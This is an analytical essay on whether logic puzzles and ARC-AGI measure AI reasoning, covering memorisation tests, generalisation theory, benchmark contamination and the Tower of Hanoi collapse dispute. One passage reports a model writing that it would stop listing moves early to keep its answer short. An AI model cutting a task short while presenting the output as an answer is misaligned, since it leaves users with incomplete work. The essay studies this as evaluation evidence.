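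LiveBench's reasoning questions were supposed to test only logical and spatial reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that they also depended substantially on other abilities. The same was true of TruthQuest, a set of Knights and Knaves puzzles. So puzzles can target a narrow set of abilities and still require others. A model that fails one may have reasoned badly, or it may have misread a clue or failed to keep track of the relevant information.

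Length is especially relevant to the difficulty of zebra puzzles. Ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, although they require no more skill at arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each deduction right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete 61% of puzzles that take 50 deductions and only 13% of those that take 200. Accumulated errors alone could therefore explain some of the steep fall in ZebraLogic scores on larger puzzles.

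Zhou and colleagues also use the scales to describe models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. The 18 abilities form a profile, which can explain and predict failures. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale exceeds its ability.

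For each of 15 language models, researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the questions' demand ratings. They measured how often it gave a question the language model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. The ratings achieved 84% on familiar benchmarks and 75% on benchmarks left out of training. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly also achieved 84% on familiar benchmarks, but only 69% on new ones. A single average score can't distinguish between questions. However, the ratings are far from perfect at separating abilities, because questions that demand a lot of logical reasoning usually demand a lot of abstraction too.

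Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend profiles. Their 10% for reasoning is made up of deduction (2%), induction (4%), understanding other minds (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%). GPT-5 got full marks for deduction but only half marks for induction and none for adapting. It also got nothing for storing new long-term memories, a separate domain worth 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with a total of 90% would be severely limited if it could not store such memories.

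*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although the underlying theory came from psychology, AI researchers chose these weights and how to adapt the tests, and should disclose those choices. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same theory but treats general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency", or being good enough in every domain, so it varies how scores are combined. GPT-5's ten domain scores have an ordinary average of 5.7 out of 10, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and even a perfect deduction score wouldn't raise it.

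### What narrow checks are good for

A suitably narrow report of a puzzle score might read: "The model solved 84% (±2 points) of 1,000 new five-by-five zebra puzzles in English, without tools and with a limit of 20,000 tokens." This is less impressive than "84% on reasoning", but another researcher could check it.

Such a result is useful for finding regressions, where a new version of a system does worse than the old one. Suppose the previous version solved 90% of another 1,000 puzzles from the same generator. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so a drop of 6 points is very unlikely to be chance. With only 100 puzzles per version, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the same drop could easily be chance. A clear drop is worth investigating, and the developer doesn't need a theory of reasoning to do so.

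Puzzles also help locate errors, because a computer can check an answer clue by clue. If most of a model's wrong answers break clues containing "immediately to the left of" but satisfy the others, the model may be reading the phrase as "somewhere to the left of". Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis partly because it also tests the benchmark. If most errors are in deduction, that is evidence that the puzzles measure deduction, but if most come from the answer format, the benchmark needs fixing.

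The same checks show whether a model follows explicit rules. If a hospital wants a rota in which nobody works two nights in a row, a model that often breaks the stated rules of a puzzle is a poor choice for writing it. If a model passes this quick first test, the hospital should then try it on real rotas.

### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind the attempt: that AI systems should do well at many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They keep only generality, but treating a puzzle score as a measure of intelligence requires the other two.

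Dhar and colleagues compare models' scores on ARC-AGI with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The models that do best on one are often not the best on the other. This is weak evidence against intelligence tests, because voters may reward a pleasant style, and a mismatch doesn't show which test is flawed. Their argument from simplicity is better. If overlapping demands can explain why scores on different tasks correlate, there is no need to assume a single underlying capacity.

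They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance across tasks:

E(M) = 𝔼[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, and Q is the range of tasks, with a probability for each. They then argue that testing a model on n independent tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating this average by a factor of about √n. If a model's accuracy varies across types of task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its score on one randomly chosen type will typically differ from the overall average by about 20 points, but its average score on 25 randomly chosen types will differ by about 4.

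Adding more puzzles of the same type only gives a more precise score for that type. Dhar and colleagues get this wrong. In their formula for a single task, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows, which implies that enough zebra puzzles would reveal a model's average performance on all tasks. An earlier line of their proof includes a separate error for the choice of tasks, which extra items don't reduce. With that error restored, their formula is one of the clearest arguments for treating puzzles as narrow checks.

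However, replacing the word "intelligence" with "generality" doesn't remove the need to decide what matters. Someone has to choose Q, and that choice is as open to dispute as Hendrycks and colleagues' weights. Dhar and colleagues also give a second measure of generality, which is high when a model's successes fall within a small range of difficulty. By that measure, a system that solves only the easiest problems is more general than one that also solves many harder ones.

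### The reply that every test is narrow

Defenders of puzzles can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Every test is narrow, including the number series that psychologists consider among the best measures of fluid ability. Freiesleben's argument is about what "reasoning" means, but something can be good evidence of a condition without being part of its meaning. Doctors rightly take a patient's temperature to check for infection, for example, even though "infection" doesn't mean "high temperature". Salaudeen and colleagues similarly allow that a test is valid for predicting an outcome if it does so reliably, even if nobody can define the ability behind it.

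This is a good reply, but it requires a strong correlation, because a moderate one would make puzzles only slightly better than guessing. Suppose that models' average scores on a broad set of tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. Without any test, a guess at a model's average will typically be off by about 20 points. A puzzle score that has a correlation of r with the average reduces this error to 20 × √(1 − r²), which is 17 points if r is 0.5, 12 points if it is 0.8 and 6 points if it is 0.95.

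The correlation also has to last. Zhou and colleagues note that the ability factors extracted from language models' scores changed within months as the set of models changed. Training on puzzles could break the correlation more directly, since it can raise puzzle scores by tens of points, as it did for Ali and colleagues. In the extreme case, a program that can only solve puzzles would get full marks. A correlation found among models that had never practised zebra puzzles would therefore be a poor guide to the general ability of a model that had practised thousands.

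## The case for counting only puzzles the system has not seen

Some researchers think a puzzle measures intelligence only if the solver could not have prepared for it. A language model's training data may contain more zebra puzzles than anyone could solve in a lifetime.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019) makes the main theoretical argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills. Developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system enormous amounts of practice. For example, a programmer can write out a method for Knights and Knaves, and the program will solve the puzzles perfectly without having learned anything.

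Chess skill is decent evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong human player must have learned the game using abilities that would also serve for learning many other things. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet uses this point to answer the complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something. He concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. By that standard, an ordinary score on logic puzzles does not demonstrate intelligence.

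François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The *scope* is the range of tasks the system can learn to do well enough, weighted by how much they matter to whoever is measuring. *Priors* are whatever the system has before it starts learning, such as a built-in notion of an object. *Experience* is the practice it gets. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far that practice falls short of preparing it for the test. Suppose two systems with the same priors both reach 90% on Knights and Knaves, one after 10 example puzzles and the other after 10,000. A benchmark would rank them equal, but on this definition the system that needed only 10 is more intelligent, at least on this task.

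Chollet makes generalisation difficulty precise with the lengths of computer programs. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) for the length when the program gets t for free. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Here Sol is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and it takes 300 bits of instructions to turn TrainSol into Sol, the difficulty is 0.3. If TrainSol already passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

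Nobody can calculate this figure for a real benchmark, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but it is still useful for thinking about puzzles. Suppose a system practises on 1,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with eight inhabitants each. Each answer takes eight bits, one per inhabitant, so a program that only stores the answers needs about 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters of code. A program that tries all 256 combinations and keeps the consistent one could well be shorter, and it would also solve every new puzzle from the same generator. The generalisation difficulty would be about zero, even though the system had never seen any of the test puzzles. Chollet's standard is therefore much stricter than a rule against reusing puzzles.

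### Changing one statement

Familiarity can measurably inflate puzzle scores. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two finished models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on Knights and Knaves puzzles, using 1,000 training puzzles for most puzzle sizes. They then changed one statement in each puzzle and tested the models again.

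On the island with two inhabitants, for example, A might now say "At least one of us is a knave" instead of "We are both knaves". If A were a knave, the statement would be true, which is impossible, so A is a knight and B is the knave. The altered puzzle is about as hard as the original, but the answer is reversed. A program checked that every change altered the answer, so a model that repeated the original answer would be wrong.

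Xie and colleagues combined the two results into a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of original puzzles the model solves, and consistency is the share of those it still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles, but only 400 of those 900 after one statement in each changes. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency is 400/900, or about 0.44, and its memorisation score is 0.5. The fine-tuned models had memorisation scores of about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight inhabitants.

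Unreliable reasoning can raise the score even without memorisation. A model that memorises nothing, reasons its way to the right answer 70% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would still score 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, because it would fail 30% of its solved puzzles after a change. The comparison between puzzles the models had trained on and puzzles they hadn't is better evidence. Accuracy was generally higher on the training puzzles, as expected, but so was the share of solved puzzles that the models failed after a change. Random mistakes alone would not produce that pattern.

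Changing the wording, such as by using new names or reordering the statements, generally reduced accuracy less than changing the logic. But accuracy fell almost to zero when the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. That is worse than guessing on a small puzzle, and it suggests that the models kept solving the usual version, which gives the wrong answer for every inhabitant.

The same experiment also found real improvement. As the models memorised more training puzzles, they solved more unseen ones. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes, even when the training data contained only answers and no working. As training went on, the models also became less likely to fail a changed version of a training puzzle they had solved. Xie and colleagues compare this to a student preparing for an exam, who may remember some of the practice questions and also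 get better at the subject. The result is awkward for anyone who would discard every score affected by practice, because the practice that made the scores misleading also created some of the ability.

These results are out of date as a guide to what models can do. Apart from OpenAI's o1, the best models tested in 2024 solved only 11% of the eight-person puzzles without fine-tuning, while o1 solved 86%. The study is still good evidence of how training on a narrow set of puzzles can affect a score.

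### Perturbation tests since 2024

A perturbation test changes an item slightly to see whether the solver still succeeds. In 2025, Bruun and Smart added irrelevant clues to puzzles, which lowered o3-mini's score by about 15 points. Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly changed only the setting, and found that models often reject their own proof steps when shown them out of context. Neither result points specifically to memorisation. Irrelevant clues can also mislead people who read carelessly, and a model may fail for a similar reason.

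*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) disputes the claim that language models only recombine patterns in text. The researchers described invented languages to several models and asked them to write in those languages. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the prompts contained no example sentences. Familiar word patterns could not explain correct output, because they would usually lead a model to make mistakes.

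Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 outputs per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without extended reasoning. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. But the models tended to slip back into plausible-sounding text, and performance varied a lot between them. The evidence supports the researchers' claim that some abstraction exists. They do not claim that the models can reason in general.

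None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Together, the tests make it hard to believe that models only retrieve answers, but they also give a tester good reason to change a puzzle before trusting the score on it.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet's remedy was to give every puzzle a different rule. His 2019 article introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. In one example from *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a blue shape moves down one step and turns red. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The tasks are supposed to need only "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, numbers, actions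 and space that some psychologists think infants have.

ARC-AGI tasks require induction, while logic puzzles require deduction. The clues of a zebra puzzle prove the answer, but a set of examples can't prove a rule, because other rules may fit them too. If the largest shape turns red in all three examples and is also the leftmost shape each time, the rule could be about size or position. The solver has to pick the rule the designer had in mind, usually the one people find natural. Applying the rule then takes a small deduction, but most of the difficulty is in finding it. A high ARC-AGI score therefore can't establish that a model is good at Knights and Knaves, and ARC-AGI is better understood as an alternative to logic puzzles than as a harder kind of logic puzzle.

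ARC-AGI has had three versions, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each new one responded to progress on the one before. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, after OpenAI's o3 did unexpectedly well on the original. It has the same format, but a task may combine several rules or have a rule that depends on context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

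People find all three versions manageable. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original version. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but this is a lenient standard because up to ten people tried each one. The average success rate on a randomly chosen task was 66%, a figure Arkoudas and Batzoglou take from the benchmark's creators.

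ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because it measures how much experience the player needs. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, says it recruited about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, and an AI system that needs more is less efficient.

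No leading system scored even 1% when the games came out (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* as of 20 November 2026, except those in the last column, which come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
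|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% | – |

ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, and ARC-AGI-2 is nearly saturated for the best models. Only ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, still shows large differences between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 4 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but 92 points behind on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that is good at finding rules in worked examples can still be bad at finding them by trial and error.

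The last two columns differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness, which also treats all companies' models alike. The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves. The score can double when the harness changes, so it doesn't measure the model alone.

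With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, which would be about $125 a game even if the test set had included all of the benchmark's 150 or so games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Whether the model learned more efficiently than people depends on whether one counts actions or dollars. Under Chollet's definition, actions are the better choice because they are a measure of experience.

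### Does ARC-AGI measure general intelligence?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou object that they know of no evidence that ARC-AGI scores correlate with *g* or with fluid reasoning, and they point out that Chollet acknowledged this gap in 2019. The tasks look like Raven's matrices, which do correlate with *g*, but tests that look alike can measure different things. In Raven's test people choose from several answers, whereas in ARC-AGI they have to construct one, which may put heavier demands on search or working memory. Some correlation is likely, but its strength is unknown.

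Their second objection is that the tasks exclude language. Seeing that two shapes are both triangles takes perceptual abstraction. Understanding that a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick are all measuring instruments takes conceptual abstraction, because the three objects look nothing alike. Science, law and mathematics depend mostly on conceptual abstraction, which people develop and share largely through words. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think coloured grids leave nearly all of it untested. Deduction, as Carroll described it, is also measured largely with verbal tasks, so excluding language leaves out the verbal deduction that logic puzzles require.

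They also think the comparison with people is unfair. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors, but people evolved to group shapes without effort and language models did not. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2026 analysis that attributed about 80% of models' failures on ARC tasks to misperceiving the grid. Wu and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-4o, which solved 19 of 100 tasks when it received the grids as numbers and none when it received and produced images. If a model can't see the shapes, its failure is weak evidence that it couldn't have found the rule.

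Defenders can reply that ARC-AGI never had to cover all of reasoning, and that it was interesting because powerful models failed at something most people can do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider this reply themselves. ARC Prize similarly describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current systems and AGI. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argues that the games strip a task down to novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real work also involves. On this view, the games leave out language and knowledge by design.

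The first reply was reasonable while models were failing, but it gives no way to interpret a score of 98.5%. Passing a test for gaps shows only that this particular gap has closed. ARC Prize acknowledged this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, saying that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of life. The second reply is a claim about criterion validity, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that zebra puzzles predict skill at scheduling. That evidence would have to show that models with higher scores on the games also cope better with unfamiliar work.

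Recent scores have also weakened some of the criticism. Poor perception may explain why GPT-4o failed, but it evidently doesn't stop the best current models. Language also plays a larger role than it first appeared to. Many successful ARC solvers translate the grids into computer code, and GPT-6 Astra kept notes on the games in its own compact shorthand. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the use of code lets learned language back into a test that was meant to exclude it. It could equally be a sign of intelligence, since finding a good notation for an unfamiliar problem is a large part of solving it. But a test that can't distinguish these two explanations has not isolated fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge. Crude methods can also do well on novel puzzles. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, came third in a preview contest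 with a search program that involved no training.

### Can a puzzle be new to a model trained on the internet?

Testers can count only unseen puzzles if they know what is in the model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, and it may include most of the public web. Even with full access, a search for matching text would miss a zebra puzzle that someone had translated or retold with different animals. Perturbation tests don't require access to the data, but as the memorisation score shows, testers using them can mistake unreliability for memorisation.

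Benchmark designers usually keep the test items secret, which protects the exact answers but can't hide the type of task. Once a benchmark is famous, developers can produce any amount of similar material. Some evidence suggests that this happened with ARC-AGI. Models usually receive the grids as digits, one for each colour. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis for that year, models used the right colours for the digits when nobody had told them the code. They must have picked it up from ARC material in training. The test was therefore not new to them, though this doesn't mean they knew the hidden answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concedes that even carefully built fixed tasks become vulnerable once training data targets them.

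Large generated logic puzzles almost completely avoid the problem of leaked items. Xie and colleagues estimate that their generator could produce about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight inhabitants, of which some 30% have a single solution. If a model had trained on a billion of those, the chance that a new one was among them would be about 3 in 10¹⁵. Generating new puzzles doesn't solve the problem for the simplest ones. So few puzzles with two inhabitants were possible that the researchers used only 200 for training instead of the usual 1,000. A model could plausibly have seen most of the small puzzles that people post as quick tests of a chatbot.

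A new puzzle from a familiar generator has different names and statements, but the method that solved the last puzzle will also solve this one. A tester who wants new content has to change the rules, for instance by adding an inhabitant who alternates between truth and lies. The standard method will then go wrong, so a solver has to reason from the stated rules. Even so, a model may have read about many variations that the tester thinks are original. Smullyan's books, for example, include "normals", who sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth.

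ARC-AGI has the same problem in a milder form. Every task has its own rule, but the rules draw on common ideas, such as moving, mirroring and filling in. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, which describes a small network trained only on ARC puzzles, Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks. The novelty is in how the concepts are combined. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a puzzle that had nothing in common with anything the solver knew would give no reason to prefer one answer to another. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 also had some preparation, since many of them had probably played other games.

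Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and the strict version of the view, on which prepared solvers don't count, would disqualify everybody. A weaker version is still defensible, on which success is stronger evidence of intelligence the less the solver's preparation resembles the test. This is close to Chollet's definition, but applying it requires an estimate of the solver's priors and experience, and both are unknown for the leading models. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during a game but not what it practised beforehand.

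This makes the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% hard to interpret. Models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar things, or developers may have trained them on many similar games, which anyone can write after playing the public ones. Both are probably true to some extent, but the score doesn't show how much each contributed. A better check would be to write games with new kinds of mechanics after a model's release and see how far its score falls. If it barely fell, practice on similar games would be a much less likely explanation for the rise.

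The equivalent is easy to make for logic puzzles, since a generator can change the rules as easily as the names. But a solver has to understand unfamiliar rules before it can reason from them, and the final score doesn't distinguish a misunderstood rule from bad reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34 points on ProofGrid's easiest writing task, largely through slips in an unfamiliar notation. The further a tester moves from puzzles that models have practised, the more the score will depend on how well the models follow new instructions, a skill that may be part of intelligence but is separate from deduction.

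## The case that failing simple puzzles rules out general intelligence

A system that has practiced a type of puzzle can solve it without being able to do much else, so some critics of language models think that solving a simple puzzle proves little. But they also think that a generally intelligent system wouldn't fail one, and that a clear failure is therefore enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence.

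If all generally intelligent systems solve simple puzzles, then a system that fails them isn't generally intelligent. This argument is valid, but its premise is too strong, since people also make mistakes on simple logic tasks. A more careful critic would say that generally intelligent systems rarely fail simple puzzles. The strength of the argument then depends on how rarely they fail, and why.

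### How much a failure proves

Suppose we think a system is as likely to be generally intelligent as not. Suppose also that a general system would pass a certain puzzle test 95% of the time, and a non-general system 70% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system is general:

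after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 14%

A pass raises the probability by 8 points, and a failure lowers it by 36. Offsetting one failure would take about six passes on independent tests. So the critics are right that a failure can be stronger evidence than a pass, and their argument doesn't depend on the false premise that general systems never fail.

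The result depends heavily on the assumption that general systems fail only 5% of the time. Suppose the answer format alone makes them fail 30% of the time, as often as non-general systems do. The probability that a system is general after a failure is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30), or 50%, the same as before the failure. A critic might reply that an awkward format would cause non-general systems to fail more often too. If the format adds an independent 30% chance of failure for both kinds of system, general systems fail 33.5% of the time and non-general ones 51%. A failure then lowers the probability to 40%, so it is still much weaker evidence than under the original assumption.

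The strength of a failure as evidence also depends on how people found it. A system that answers 99.9% of easy questions correctly will almost certainly get at least one wrong if people try 5,000 of them. If someone then posts only the mistake on social media, it is weak evidence about whether the system is general, because nearly any imperfect system would have produced one. A failure is much better evidence when the tester chose the puzzle in advance.

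### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

The best-known dispute about such failures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles that the General Problem Solver could handle in the 1950s. To move a stack of n discs, the solver has to move the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

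This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. Eight discs need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used this puzzle and three others to study reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The team chose puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without this working, along with o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move. Accuracy fell to around zero on all four puzzles once they were large enough.

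| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Approximate point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 discs |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
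| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. Extended reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles but only delayed the collapse on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, then wrote less as they approached the difficulty at which they failed, even though they had plenty of room to continue.

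Two other results are harder to dismiss. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy didn't improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four on River Crossing with three pairs. They suspect that the models had seen fewer River Crossing puzzles in training. This isn't very convincing for the three-pair version, because it closely resembles the "jealous husbands" puzzle, which has been in print for centuries. A simpler explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi needs no search once the solver knows the method, whereas River Crossing requires looking ahead.

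Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957 and that first-term computer science students still solve it. If a billion-dollar system can't, he wrote, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "seem truly remote".

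Marcus himself raised the objection that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. He argued that people fail partly because their memories are limited, which doesn't excuse a computer's mistakes. This answer saves the argument only by changing what "general intelligence" means. If it requires writing out 255 moves without an error, most people don't have it, and a system's failure no longer shows that it falls short of human intelligence.

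Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, gave Marcus a version of the argument that avoids this problem. Mirzadeh said the models' written steps didn't look logical, since even the right method didn't help them. This doesn't require that people have no limits, but as a claim about how the models fail, it needs evidence about what causes their errors.

### Typing, arithmetic and other explanations

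Within days, critics attributed the failures to the experiment. Lawsen (2025) made three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written mostly by Claude Opus.

The first concern was length. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes about 82,000. The models could write at most 64,000, so they could not finish the largest puzzles in the original experiment. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern and removed puzzles with more than 12 discs from a revised version. But the models were already failing at eight discs, which need only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

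Stopping early can't be the whole explanation either. A model that stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues' checker found wrong moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came 40 to 50 moves into a 255-move solution. A model might still have cut its working short and then filled in the list carelessly, which would fit the drop in working on larger puzzles.

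Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat with k seats can carry n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. In these puzzles the boat had three seats, so no more than five pairs could cross, but the original experiment included puzzles with more. A model that correctly said they were unsolvable would have scored zero. This was a serious mistake, and it shows how a test can make failure certain for any system, however intelligent. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles too. Their main result still held, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and three pairs can cross in a two-seat boat.

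Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for a reliable figure. A person who had to list 32,767 moves would be wise to write a program too, and a model that does so arguably shows better judgement than one that lists every move itself.

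But the program is a standard exercise for beginners, so the models had probably seen it many times. Shojaee and colleagues compare the use of code to a student who wants software to do the integration in a calculus exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison is partly fair, but a teacher checking whether someone understands the Tower of Hanoi wouldn't ask for 255 moves either. It would be better to change the puzzle, perhaps by starting from a jumbled position or restricting which pegs a disc may visit, and then ask for a program. A memorised answer would then be useless, and the model wouldn't have to write out a long list of moves.

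Another explanation is that small errors add up, as they may on large zebra puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that solves 80% of puzzles at one size should solve about 64% at the next, then 41%, 17% and 3%. Its accuracy seems to collapse even though its reliability on each move stays the same.

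Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this idea by running DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so that it always chose the most likely next token. Its accuracy still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine, and they concluded that sampling wasn't the main cause. That is reasonable, but a model can also make mistakes without any randomness, and it will repeat the same ones on every run.

The explanation fits the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. According to Marcus, it solved just under 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight. If its errors had only accumulated at a constant rate, it should have solved over 60% of the eight-disc puzzles. Something else must have changed between seven discs and eight, and a plausible cause is the models' tendency to do less reasoning on larger puzzles.

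### Later tests of the collapse

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four discs. The copies rarely made illegal moves but often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

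This makes output length an unlikely explanation for the failures, at least for that model. Accumulated errors could still explain them, because splitting 255 moves into short requests leaves as many chances for a mistake. The endless back-and-forth is more worrying, since a solver with a firm grasp of the method would know the next move.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve them with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which took up to 200 correct moves. It also had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair size that the earlier models had failed. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat were the hardest, because very few sequences of crossings solve them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a model that fails at one size may succeed at a much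 larger one.

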